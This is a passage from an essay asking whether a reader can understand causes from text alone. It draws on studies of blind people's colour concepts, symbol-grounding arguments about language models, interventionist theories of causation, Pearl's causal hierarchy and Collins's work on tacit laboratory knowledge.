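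Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 65% of the sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of the blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half the blind participants thought hippos had fur, as most land mammals do. This kind of reasoning is sometimes more accurate than sight. Sharks have scales that are too fine to see easily, and 55% of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, as fish do, while 75% of the sighted said they have skin.

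Locke's explanation may still be partly right. Blind people have felt round things, so they learn as much as anyone from hearing that something is round, but they have no remembered colour to attach to the bear when they hear that it is white. Kim and colleagues say that their data can't rule this out.

The group's next study covered reasons as well as facts. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that Judy Kim and colleagues asked 20 adults blind from birth and 19 sighted adults for a common colour of each of 54 objects. Only half the blind participants said that bananas were yellow, while nearly all the sighted participants did. The researchers then asked how likely it was that two things of the same kind would share a colour. Both groups thought it likely for natural things, such as two strawberries, and for manufactured things whose colour serves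 a purpose, such as two stop signs, but less likely for two books.

The participants could conceivably have learned these answers one object at a time, so the researchers also described an imaginary island. Its people used green gems called enlys for power and yellow devices called kanpas for spraying chemicals around the home. None of the participants had seen or read about these objects before, but the blind and sighted groups again drew similar distinctions between them.

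In a third experiment, blind and sighted participants explained why things have the colours they do. For natural objects, about a third of each group said "it just is that way", and a similar share described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For objects such as stop signs, about half of each group cited convention and a quarter said the colour made the thing easier to see. The groups differed more on manufactured objects whose colour has no function, where 64% of one group and 44% of the other cited somebody's taste. These results show that the blind participants explained colour about as well as the sighted participants, but not that either group explained it well, since "it just is that way" explains little.

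Many of the blind participants didn't know that bananas are yellow, but they knew that two bananas would probably match in colour and could say what sort of process was responsible. The son in Pritchard's example was in the opposite position, because his father had given him a fact but no idea of the reason behind it. Even when blind people know the colours, they may make little use of them. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites an earlier experiment in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but ignored colour when sorting them into groups.

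*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether blind people infer appearance from causes. In the study, 19 blind and 59 sighted adults estimated how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects would have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and having many colours helped only one of each pair to do its job. Both groups estimated more colours for that one. Individual blind participants' estimates correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. A sighted participant explained an estimate for the fairy-tale book from observation, saying that the ones at home were colourful. A blind participant gave a causal reason, that such books are for children and colours grab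 a child's attention.

These studies are small, but they make it hard to argue that people must perceive an effect to understand what causes it. They don't show that someone could understand causes without any perception at all. The blind participants had handled books, eaten fruit and dealt with children, and they could use that experience when they reasoned about colour.

### The dictionary and the octopus

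A text-trained model has no sense of touch or hearing. Critics of such models often start from the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out in 1990. According to the Blog of the APA's *I, Large Language Model* (2025), Harnad asks us to imagine learning Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. People who decipher lost scripts manage something similar, but Harnad pointed out that they already know a language and a world for it to describe.

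Harnad's solution was to ground a basic set of symbols in perception and build the rest from these by description. In his example, someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn from a sentence what a zebra is and will recognise one at the zoo. Ben has plenty of grounded words, so the symbol grounding problem doesn't apply to him as it does to a learner who has only text. Mary lacks one group of concepts, but that learner wouldn't know what "length", "swing" or "because" meant either.

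The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the same worry to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it learns from patterns in the messages to predict how one islander will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can get by with a compliment. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it can't give a useful answer. Chalmers quotes Bender and Koller's conclusion that a system trained only on form "lacks the ability to connect its utterances to the world".

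The bear is a better test than the tomato because the islander needs to know what sticks do to bears. But the octopus fails both because it has never met a stick or a bear and because it has read only what two people happened to write to each other, which may never have mentioned fighting off animals. A current language model was trained on a great deal of text about sticks and bears, and it gives sensible advice when asked. This suggests that the octopus lacks relevant text as well as experience. Bender and Koller could reply that the islander supplies the meaning herself when she reads a sensible message and acts on it. She does, but that doesn't explain why the message contained good advice about a new emergency.

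### Referring through other people

Another reply is that people can use a word to refer to something they have never encountered. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he still meant elms when he said "elm", because some people in his community could tell them apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2023 that language models' words may refer in a similar way. Chalmers makes the same point about a person who has only read about Barack Obama. The reader can think about Obama because the name in the newspaper traces back to him through a chain of writers and speakers.

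The reply seems right about reference, but people can refer to things they know almost nothing about, as Putnam did with elms. Chalmers uses another of Putnam's stories, about a distant planet just like Earth except that its rivers contain a different substance, XYZ, which people there call "water". Two internally identical beings, one on each planet, would use "water" for different substances because they learned the word from different communities, yet they would give the same explanations and predictions. So what a word refers to can depend on history alone, while understanding why something happens also depends on what the person can do. Ben's community can determine what his words refer to, but he still has to follow the energy argument himself.

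### Thinking without any senses

Chalmers disputes the more general claim that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. Aristotle, Aquinas and Hume held versions of this claim, although Aquinas allowed that angels think without senses. Chalmers argues that there could be *pure thinkers*, beings that think but have never had senses or mental imagery.

1. We can coherently imagine a being that does nothing but arithmetic, and proves, say, that there are infinitely many prime numbers.
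2. If we can coherently imagine something, it is possible unless there is some specific reason why not.
3. Nobody has found such a reason in this case.
4. So pure thinkers are possible.

The reason in the second step might be a hidden fact about thinking. People could once imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but chemistry showed that all water is H₂O. Perhaps all thinking similarly involves some process that needs senses. Chalmers considers the likely candidates, including theories that concepts consist of stored perceptions or that thought depends on the body. He finds good evidence that *some* thinking works this way but poor evidence that *all* of it does, and calls these arguments "far from conclusive". Human cases can't settle the question, because no known person has lacked every sense from birth, including the bodily ones, and Chalmers thinks such a person would very probably never learn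 to think.

Whether a pure thinker could exist matters less here than what it could think. Chalmers allows it the concepts of number, object, truth, cause, law and chance, because he thinks the senses aren't essential to having them. It would lack the full concepts of red, pain, walking and dancing, and it would have space as a mathematical structure but perhaps not as people experience it. So it could still entertain a hypothesis with the form of the pendulum law, that one quantity grows as the square root of a second and doesn't depend on a third, and that the first changes because the second does.

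A being with no input would have trouble finding out whether the hypothesis was true, because it has no evidence about pendulums and could invent many other laws that seemed just as good. Chalmers therefore adds a *thinker/talker*, which can take in and produce language but has no other senses. It could learn scientific laws from testimony. If someone told it that a lamp hangs on a two-metre chain, it could work out that the lamp takes about 2.8 seconds to swing out and back. It couldn't notice a lamp nobody had told it about, but the same is true of Ben while he is reading.

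On Chalmers's account, a thinker without senses cannot fully have some concepts, but it can still fully have the concept of cause. He also points out that texts about colour come mostly from people who have seen it, so a model that learns from them is indirectly connected to what those people saw.

Chalmers argues that if all the information in a set of pictures were written out as text, a powerful enough language model should do about as well from the text as from the pictures. He cites work by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues, who found that models trained on text about colours arrange them in almost the same pattern as models trained on both text and images. The pattern includes relations such as red being closer to orange than to blue. Blind adults know such relations, and so does Mary, the colour scientist who has never seen colour. Knowing them is a large part of what one needs to explain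 colour, but it wouldn't tell anyone what red looks like.

### How closely do language models match human concepts?

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four language models' ratings of about 4,400 English words with ratings that earlier projects had collected from people. Some ratings concerned general features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others concerned how far people experience the thing through each of six senses, or through actions with each of five parts of the body. For "flower", one question was how much one experiences it by smelling. The researchers gave the models the same instructions people had received, except that they asked how far *human beings* experience each thing, because the models kept answering that they had no body.

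They then compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model's agreement was lower.

| Model | General features (7 scales) | Senses (6 scales) | Actions (5 scales) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

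Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 and Gemini as trained on images as well as text, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM as trained on text alone. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features most closely related to sight, and how closely a feature was related to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, it accounted for 26%. Training on images may be the reason, but the models in each pair surely differ in other ways, and the companies disclose little about how they built them. The models also date mostly from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of how today's models would do.

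A follow-up suggests that the missing information can come in writing. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's ratings of English words. They compared how the model and people arranged words by similarity across the senses and actions, and found that the training raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words and also improved the model's ratings for actions, although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses. Training on questions and answers helped much less.

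The model could not smell or touch anything, but ratings that people had given from their own experience closed much of the gap. A sceptic could say that the model learned how people fill in rating scales and little about flowers, and the weak result from questions and answers is consistent with that. But the original gap was also measured in ratings, so if a higher score doesn't show that a model has gained a concept, it is hard to see how a lower score showed that it lacked one.

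These ratings test sensory concepts and have almost no bearing on whether a model understands causes. A model could misrate the smell of flowers on a five-point scale and still explain correctly that scent attracts insects and that insects carry pollen. The task that Hauptman and colleagues gave to blind and sighted adults is a closer test of causal understanding, because the answers depend on why an object has its colours. They also gave it to GPT-4, which they describe as text-only, although Xu and colleagues classify GPT-4 as trained on images. Like people, GPT-4 gave higher estimates for objects whose colour helps them do their job. Its estimates correlated at about 0.5 with people's, but its estimate for scrapbooking tape was far off. When asked to justify its answer about instruction manuals, it began with "Most I've seen", though it had presumably seen none. It talked as a sighted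 person would, so its explanations are poor evidence of how it reached its estimates. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether it used anything like a causal model or drew on a large memory of text.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that a system can't understand causality unless its symbols are connected to something outside them that behaves consistently, though that something needn't be physical. They define intelligence as having motivation, being able to predict, understanding causality and learning from experience. They say all of these except prediction need such grounding, since language models predict text very well from its statistics. Their example of grounding without a body is a language model that works on the internet, writes its own tools and tries to earn money. It can see which of its products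 sell and change its plans accordingly.

They hold that understanding causes also requires interaction, in which an agent acts, sees what changes and acts again. Without it, a program could imitate patterns but "could not generalize its capabilities beyond what it is trained on". Their evidence is that language models perform better when they can use tools. This supports the claim that interaction helps, but it doesn't show that interaction is necessary. Their argument also depends partly on defining causal understanding as identifying how changes in one's own perception and action change the environment. Most causal understanding isn't about the effects of one's own actions. For example, people understand why the Moon raises tides without ever having moved it.

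Blind adults are a difficult case for the strong claim. They can't change a colour and see what follows, yet they explained why stop signs are red about as well as sighted people did. Ma and Narayanan could answer that these adults learned what a cause is by acting on the world in many other ways. That is a reasonable answer, but it would require only that a person has interacted with something at some time, and Ben has done that too.

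They also say that the responsive surroundings may be digital, provided that they follow consistent rules. This is fine when one wants to understand something digital, such as internet sales, but it is less helpful for pendulums. Suppose Ben has a computer program that calculates each period from the small-swing formula in his book. He can change the length and get consistent feedback, but that feedback comes from the formula, not from a pendulum, so it will be as wrong about large swings as the formula is.

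## Must one intervene on a system to understand what causes what?

Ben's program responds when he changes the length, but he never changes a real pendulum. Some philosophers think that the idea of a cause comes from changing real things. Georg Henrik von Wright argued in 1971 that to think of something as a cause is to think of it as a thing one could do to bring about the effect. In 1993 Peter Menzies and Huw Price developed this thought into an *agency theory* of causation, in which A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B.

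Defining a cause in terms of "bringing about" would be circular if people needed the idea of a cause to understand that phrase. Menzies and Price reply that we all learn what it means from experience, because from an early age we do one thing and thereby achieve another. They call this "direct non-linguistic acquaintance" with the concept (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If they are right, understanding any cause requires some contact with the world.

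Ben meets this condition, as he met Ma and Narayanan's, because he has acted on plenty of other things. The theory might not exclude a being that had never acted. Menzies and Price compared causation with colour, and adults blind from birth can explain colours they know about only from other people. A being that had never acted might learn about causes second-hand too.

### Causes that nobody can change

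The standard objection to the agency theory is that many events have causes no one can manipulate. Friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, but no one can manipulate continental plates. No one can change the mass of a star or prevent a past eruption either.

Menzies and Price answer that the earthquake resembles situations that people can manipulate, such as seismologists' artificial simulations of moving plates. James Woodward, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, points out that small models often fail to scale up, because processes that hardly matter in the model matter a great deal in the real thing. Knowing that a model resembles the Earth in the right way requires knowing that the same causes operate in both, but their theory was supposed to explain what causes are without assuming that we already know.

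Acting freely is also not enough to reveal a cause. Someone might watch the air pressure and freely choose to set a barometer's needle to match it. Storms would then follow the low settings, though the needle doesn't cause them. A doctor who freely gives a patient a useless pill may see the patient recover because the patient expected to. Identifying the cause depends on how a change reaches the effect, not on whether a free agent made it.

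Woodward therefore defines an intervention by its place among causes. To show whether X causes Y, an intervention on X has to meet four conditions:

- It alone determines the value of X.
- It affects Y, if at all, only through X.
- It does not itself result from something that affects Y by another route.
- It leaves alone every cause of Y that does not lie on the path through X.

The man with the barometer breaks the third condition. The doctor breaks the second, and Ana could easily do the same. Suppose she swaps a lead ball with a 2-centimetre radius for one with a 5-centimetre radius on the same one-metre cord. The new ball is heavier, but its centre also hangs 3 centimetres lower, which makes the pendulum longer and adds about 0.03 seconds to each swing. If she times fifty swings she will notice the difference, and she may well conclude, wrongly, that weight slows a pendulum down, even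 though she intervened on a real one.

An intervention in Woodward's sense may not be physically possible. Any body massive enough to drag the Moon into a new orbit would pull on the sea as well, so perhaps nothing could change the Moon's pull without also affecting the tides by another route. But we can still work out what would happen if something did. The force that raises tides falls with the cube of the distance, so a Moon twice as far away would raise them with an eighth of the force. Woodward counts an intervention as possible if a well-grounded theory lets us reliably work out what would happen under it.

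He does think that some supposed interventions make no sense. Nobody has a coherent idea of what it would be to turn a raven into a lizard, so it is unclear what "being a raven causes blackness" means, and a biologist would do better to talk about the genes for pigment. But the idea of moving the Moon does make sense. Everyone who knows how that would affect the tides has worked it out from a theory, so Ana and Ben are in the same position.

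Price has since conceded that the agency theory lacked some things Woodward was right to stress, but he still holds that our idea of a cause depends on our point of view as agents. That may be true of where the idea comes from, but it doesn't follow that each person has to find out about each cause by acting on it. *On The Foundations Of Agency-Manipulability Theories Of Causation* describes a similar mistake, arguing that misreadings of von Wright and his predecessors have led philosophers to confuse what causation is with how people find out about it.

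### What would have happened otherwise

In his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, Woodward applies the same idea to explanation. A good explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. An astronomer who understands why the Sun is still shining can say that it would have burned out long ago if it had been ten times as heavy.

Ben's formula alone does not show whether the length determines the period or the period determines the length. T = 2π√(L/g) can also be written as L = gT²/4π², which gives the length from the period. Suppose Ana moves the weight on her one-metre cord to and fro by hand, once every four seconds. The rearranged formula gives a length of about 4 metres, but the cord is still 1 metre long. Changing the length changes the period of a free swing, but changing the period does not change the length. Ben therefore also needs to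 know that the length determines the period, and he can learn this from half a sentence in his book.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects that Woodward's approach ties causes too closely to one kind of test. Woodward replies that people can test causal claims in other ways, including with purely observational data. On his view, these tests still confirm a claim about what would happen under an intervention. Interventions are therefore part of what a causal claim means, but someone can understand and accept the claim without carrying one out.

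### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. The table follows *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020).

| Level | Activity | Typical question | Notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | What does a symptom tell us about the disease? | P(y \| x) |
| Intervention | Doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? | P(y \| do(x)) |
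| Counterfactual | Imagining | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | P(y would have held under x, given what happened) |

One can answer questions at all three levels with a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable's value from its causes and some chance factors. To find the effect of do(X = x), one replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged.

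Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented disease. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to it. Of the resistant patients, 95% have high blood pressure, and none of the non-resistant patients do. Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of those without it. All resistant patients who take the drug survive, and all non-resistant patients who take it die. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of non-resistant patients survive.

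In the hospital's records alone, 74% of the treated patients survived and 32% of the untreated, which makes the drug look excellent. But if everybody were made to take it, only the resistant quarter would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. The doctors do better than either policy, with 44% surviving, because they mostly give the drug to the people it helps. The equations can also be used to calculate a counterfactual, that only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug.

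### Two boxes with the same record

Suppose a sealed box has a red lamp and a green lamp on the front. Every minute, each lamp is either on or off. The box might work in one of two ways.

In box A, the red lamp comes on at random half the time. The green lamp has a sensor pointed at the red one and matches it 80% of the time. In box B, the lamps don't affect each other. A hidden device tosses a fair coin every minute. The red lamp comes on whenever the coin lands heads, and the green lamp follows the coin with 80% accuracy.

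X = 1 means the red lamp is on, and Y = 1 means the green lamp is on. Over 1,000 minutes, either box will show both lamps on for about 400 minutes, both off for about 400, only the red on for about 100 and only the green on for about 100. P(Y=1 | X=1) is therefore 0.8 and P(Y=1 | X=0) is 0.2 for both boxes, so Ana could not tell which one she had even after watching the lamps for a year.

She can find out by wiring the red lamp to a battery so that it stays on. In box A, the sensor detects the red light and the green lamp comes on 80% of the time, as before. In box B, the green lamp still depends on the coin, which lands heads half the time. The lamp has an 80% chance of coming on after heads and a 20% chance after tails, so its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

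| Chance that the green lamp is on | Box A | Box B |
|---|---|---|
| When the red lamp happens to be on | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| When the red lamp happens to be off | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| When Ana forces the red lamp on | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| When Ana forces the red lamp off | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Suppose Ana forces the red lamp on for 100 minutes and the green lamp comes on in 79 of them. In box B, the chance of 79 or more is about two in a billion, so she has box A. She then writes to Ben to tell him what she did and what happened. If Ben knows the two possible designs, he can do the same calculation, reach the same conclusion, and answer every what-if question about the box that Ana can.

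The remaining difference is that Ben has to trust her. If he thought the two boxes equally likely before reading her letter, and thinks one such letter in a hundred points to the wrong box, the letter should make him 99% sure it is box A. A second letter from someone who tested the box independently would make him 99.99% sure. Ana might be surer than that, but she can also make mistakes, such as wiring her battery to both lamps.

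Experiments alone would also leave something out. If the box is B and Ana only ever forces the red lamp on or off, she will find the green lamp on half the time either way. She might conclude that the lamps are unrelated and never learn that, when she leaves them alone, the red lamp being on is a good sign that the green one is on too. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that interventional data do not determine observational data, even though people usually think of interventions as more informative.

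### The causal hierarchy theorem

The two boxes are a typical case. Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which covers every structural causal model with finitely many variables and no causal loops. For almost all such models, a complete record of what the system does when left alone doesn't settle every question about what interventions would do, and the results of every possible experiment don't settle every counterfactual.

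"Almost all" means that a model picked at random, using any smooth probability distribution, has zero chance of being an exception. One exception is a model in which a fair coin sets X and Y copies X. Anyone who knows the results of all observations and experiments on it can work out every counterfactual. Exceptions occur only in the step from experiments to counterfactuals. There are none in the step from observation to intervention, because for every model there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention.

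Ana's experiments therefore have limits too. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives a simple model that shows this. Suppose that in a trial, half the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill without it and keep everyone else from recovering. No trial of this kind can tell these two cases apart, however many patients take part, because no patient can both take the drug and not take it. Ibeling and Icard also prove that statistics cannot verify any assumption strong enough to justify inferring counterfactuals from experiments in general. To say what would have happened to a particular patient, the person who ran the trial needs to know how the drug works, just as people who only read about the trial do.

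More observations of the same kind don't help either. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image-recognition networks on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink was correlated with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers didn't match the digits' shapes on 26% of the edits. The training pictures could not show whether shape or colour was supposed to matter.

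Khanzadeh and colleagues then chose edits on which the remaining hypotheses about a network disagreed, and discarded the hypotheses that turned out wrong. They needed an average of 13.6 edits per picture to establish how a network would respond to all the other edits they allowed. Their guarantee holds only if the true account is among the hypotheses they started with, so conclusions from well-chosen interventions depend on prior assumptions too.

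### Praying for rain in Murcia

Church records from the Spanish city of Murcia contain a real case of the two-box problem. *Praying for Rain* (Espín-Sánchez, Gil-Guirado and Ryan, 2023) compares the dates of the church's prayers for rain between 1600 and 1836 with notable rainfalls in the town council's separate records. Notable rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed in the previous month.

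The economists' explanation is that in Murcia, the chance of rain on a given day rises as a dry spell gets longer, and people pray during long dry spells. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, diagrams the two hypotheses, one with an arrow from prayer to rain and the other with arrows from drought to both. In the second, drought is a common cause, like the hidden coin. If that diagram is right, praying on an ordinary day for a softball game to be rained out would have no effect.

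The priests prayed for rain, and rain often followed. Menzies and Price think this experience of acting and getting what we want gives us the idea of a cause. But the prayers were not interventions in Woodward's sense, because the drought that prompted them also made rain more likely. The church also kept praying until it rained and then declared success. Choosing the days of prayer by lot for a few years would have shown the priests whether prayer brought rain, which they could not learn from two centuries of praying in this way.

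Espín-Sánchez and colleagues also could not tell from the records alone whether prayer brings rain. Prayer still helped to predict rain after they accounted for recent rainfall, and it did so within a given month of the year. Perhaps the priests also noticed clouds or changes in the wind that nobody wrote down. A reader who assumed that the rainfall records captured everything relevant would have to conclude that prayer brings rain. The economists avoid this conclusion because their model assumes that a religious leader "cannot in fact bring rain". That assumption is very reasonable, but it comes from their knowledge of weather, not from the church's books.

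They also quote Xunzi, a Chinese philosopher of the third century BCE, on what it means when people sacrifice and it then rains: "It is the same as not sacrificing and having it rain." Xunzi presumably made this counterfactual claim without running an experiment.

### Causes without experiments

Pearl's note *3 layer causal hierarchy* gives two ways of finding the effects of an intervention. One is a randomised trial, and the other is a calculation from a causal model. Suppose that somebody tells Ben that long dry spells are the only thing that affects both prayer and rain in some town. He has the town's records for 1,000 days, with these invented figures:

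| | Days with prayer | Rain on those days | Days without prayer | Rain on those days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long dry spell (200 days) | 160 | 48 (30%) | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| Other times (800 days) | 80 | 8 (10%) | 720 | 72 (10%) |
| All days | 240 | 56 (23%) | 760 | 84 (11%) |

Over all days, rain is twice as common with prayer as without it. But in long dry spells the chance of rain is 30% with or without prayer, and at other times it is 10% with or without prayer. To find P(rain | do(prayer)), Ben weights these two figures by how common each kind of day is overall, instead of how common it is among days with prayer. This gives 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%. The calculation for no prayer also gives 14%, so Ben can conclude without running an experiment that prayer makes no difference.

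*Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) describes this as the normal situation when people know the causal diagram and have data on all the relevant variables. They can then answer any reasonable question about effects by estimating ordinary conditional probabilities. The answer depends on the diagram being correct, and Ben could not have detected an error in the diagram from his arithmetic.

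Observations can sometimes reveal the direction of a cause, given enough assumptions about its form. Suppose X is the roll of one die and Y is the total after adding a second roll. The part of Y that X doesn't account for is the second roll, which has the same spread whatever X was. In the other direction, the best straight-line guess of X from Y is half of Y. When Y is 12, X must be 6 and the guess is exactly right. When Y is 7, X could be anything from 1 to 6, and the guess may be off by as much as 2.5. The errors depend on Y, which they would not do if Y were the cause under the same assumptions. Ibeling and Icard cite the general result that observational data are enough if the causes act linearly and the chance factors are independent and don't follow the bell curve.

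All of this depends on assumptions that the same data cannot establish, above all that there are no hidden common causes. Kungurtsev, Christov Moore and colleagues (2025), in *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains*, think this last assumption rarely holds, because most systems of interest are open to influences that nobody has measured. *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that researchers often leave the assumptions in their causal diagrams implicit. Ben therefore risks thinking that a conclusion rests on the data when it rests on a diagram that the researchers never defended. Ana can protect herself by running the experiment, if she can change the system.

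### Writing down what an experiment found

Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, measures in bits, or yes-or-no answers, how much information a person lacks after only watching a system. For the box with two lamps, the missing information is one bit, since the box is either A or B, but the number can grow quickly.

One of Emadi's constructions works like a lighting system with a master switch, ten relays and ten lamps. The relays turn on and off with the master switch. Each lamp lights only if the master switch and every relay wired to that lamp are on. Someone who only watches will see everything on or everything off, however the relays and lamps are connected. There are 100 possible connections, each present or absent, so 2¹⁰⁰ wirings would look the same, and no amount of watching would help the observer do better than a blind guess at the right one. But an experimenter can hold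 one relay off while the master switch is on and see which lamps go dark. Ten such tests, one per relay, reveal the whole wiring.

The experimenter can then write the result as a ten-by-ten grid with a tick for each connection, which takes only 100 bits. Anyone who has the grid and knows how the parts work can predict the effect of holding off any combination of relays, including combinations the experimenter never tried.

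Emadi shows that observations and a diagram of what affects what leave almost no causal information missing when no two variables share a hidden cause and every combination of values sometimes occurs. When variables do share hidden causes, the diagram is not enough, and the missing information grows in proportion to the number of variables. That information would have to come from experiments or further assumptions, but a reader can still learn it from a written account.

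Bareinboim and colleagues sum up their theorem with Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out". Knowing what an intervention would do requires either the results of interventions or causal assumptions. The proof doesn't depend on where these came from, and Ana's letter about the lamps contains them just as her memory does. Pearl uses the slogan to argue that neural networks cannot learn causes from statistical patterns alone, but this doesn't apply to Ben, because his book includes statements about causes. He might have learned more easily by forcing the lamps himself, but the theorem doesn't address that.

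The theorem also doesn't ensure that Ben's information is current. If an electrician rewires a relay after Ben receives the postcard, every prediction involving that relay may be wrong. Watching the lamps longer won't reveal the change, because they will still all come on and go off together. Somebody has to hold the relay off again and tell him which lamps go dark.

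## What do laboratory workers know that written accounts leave out?

An experimenter can tell Ben which lamps go dark because holding a relay off is easy to do and easy to describe, but much laboratory work is neither. Since the early 1970s the British sociologist Harry Collins has studied what physicists learn from one another in person and fail to learn from print. He calls this *tacit knowledge*, a term he takes from the chemist Michael Polanyi. It means knowledge that people can pass on by personal contact but have not put, or cannot put, into words, formulas or diagrams.

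### A laser that nobody built from print alone

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, which sends electricity through carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure a current tends to collapse into a spark, so the laser uses pulses too short for a spark to form. The device was modest, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

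For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using only written sources, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that got a laser working had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had taken in someone who had worked at such a laboratory. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who knew all the particulars but had never built a laser.

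Written accounts are incomplete partly because of secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article gives "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Hosts let visitors look around and answered their questions, but some didn't volunteer what the visitors hadn't thought to ask about.

Other gaps had nothing to do with secrecy. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins said that people who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the laser's big, heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a lead up to the top electrode. The long lead had too much inductance, which makes a current slow to change, so the laser didn't work. People who had seen a working laser copied the awkward metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, which kept the lead short.

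Written instructions could also mislead by being too exact. One laboratory passed on the equations for the electrodes' curved shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a British group found impossible. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes it had filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

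This is good evidence that the papers of the time were not enough, but weaker evidence that no paper could be. The early authors mostly wanted to establish priority. A later article gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making the cutting tool. When Collins was writing, an American laboratory had set out to follow it, after telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. Personal contact was not always enough either. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up.

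Being able to build the laser was also different from understanding it. One physicist told Collins he had four theories of how the devices worked, which contradicted each other.

### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

The sapphire case concerns the quality factor, Q, which measures how slowly a crystal's ringing dies away after the crystal is struck. If the crystal vibrates f times a second, the vibration shrinks to half its size in about 0.22 × Q/f seconds. Gravitational-wave detectors use lasers to look for tiny distortions of space, and physicists wanted mirrors with a very high Q for them because such mirrors add less noise.

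For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University reported quality factors of up to 400 million for sapphire. At that value, a small crystal vibrating 40,000 times a second takes 37 minutes to lose half its amplitude. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow never got above about 50 million, which corresponds to less than five minutes. Some Western physicists wondered whether the Russians had special crystals, and some doubted the results.

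*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) followed the Glasgow group. The experimenters hung a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing with an electric field and used a laser to watch the vibration fade. Energy that leaked into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air made the measured Q too low, while very little could make it too high.

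In the summer of 1998 the Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left behind a crystal that was supposed to reach 100 million. The Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks, hung it in 20 different ways and never got above about 20 million. When they told him, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal wasn't as good as he had said.

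He came back in 1999 with another one. After spending 90 hours in the laboratory in a week, the group measured more than 100 million for the first time in the West. They got a similar result from a crystal grown in America, and a member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

The Glasgow physicists had been hanging the crystals from steel piano wire, but Checkhov used very fine Chinese silk on a much shorter loop. They had pumped air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before each run, and he halved the time because a rougher vacuum was good enough for practice runs. They had tended to accept an answer if several runs in a morning agreed, whereas he would go on making tiny adjustments for days.

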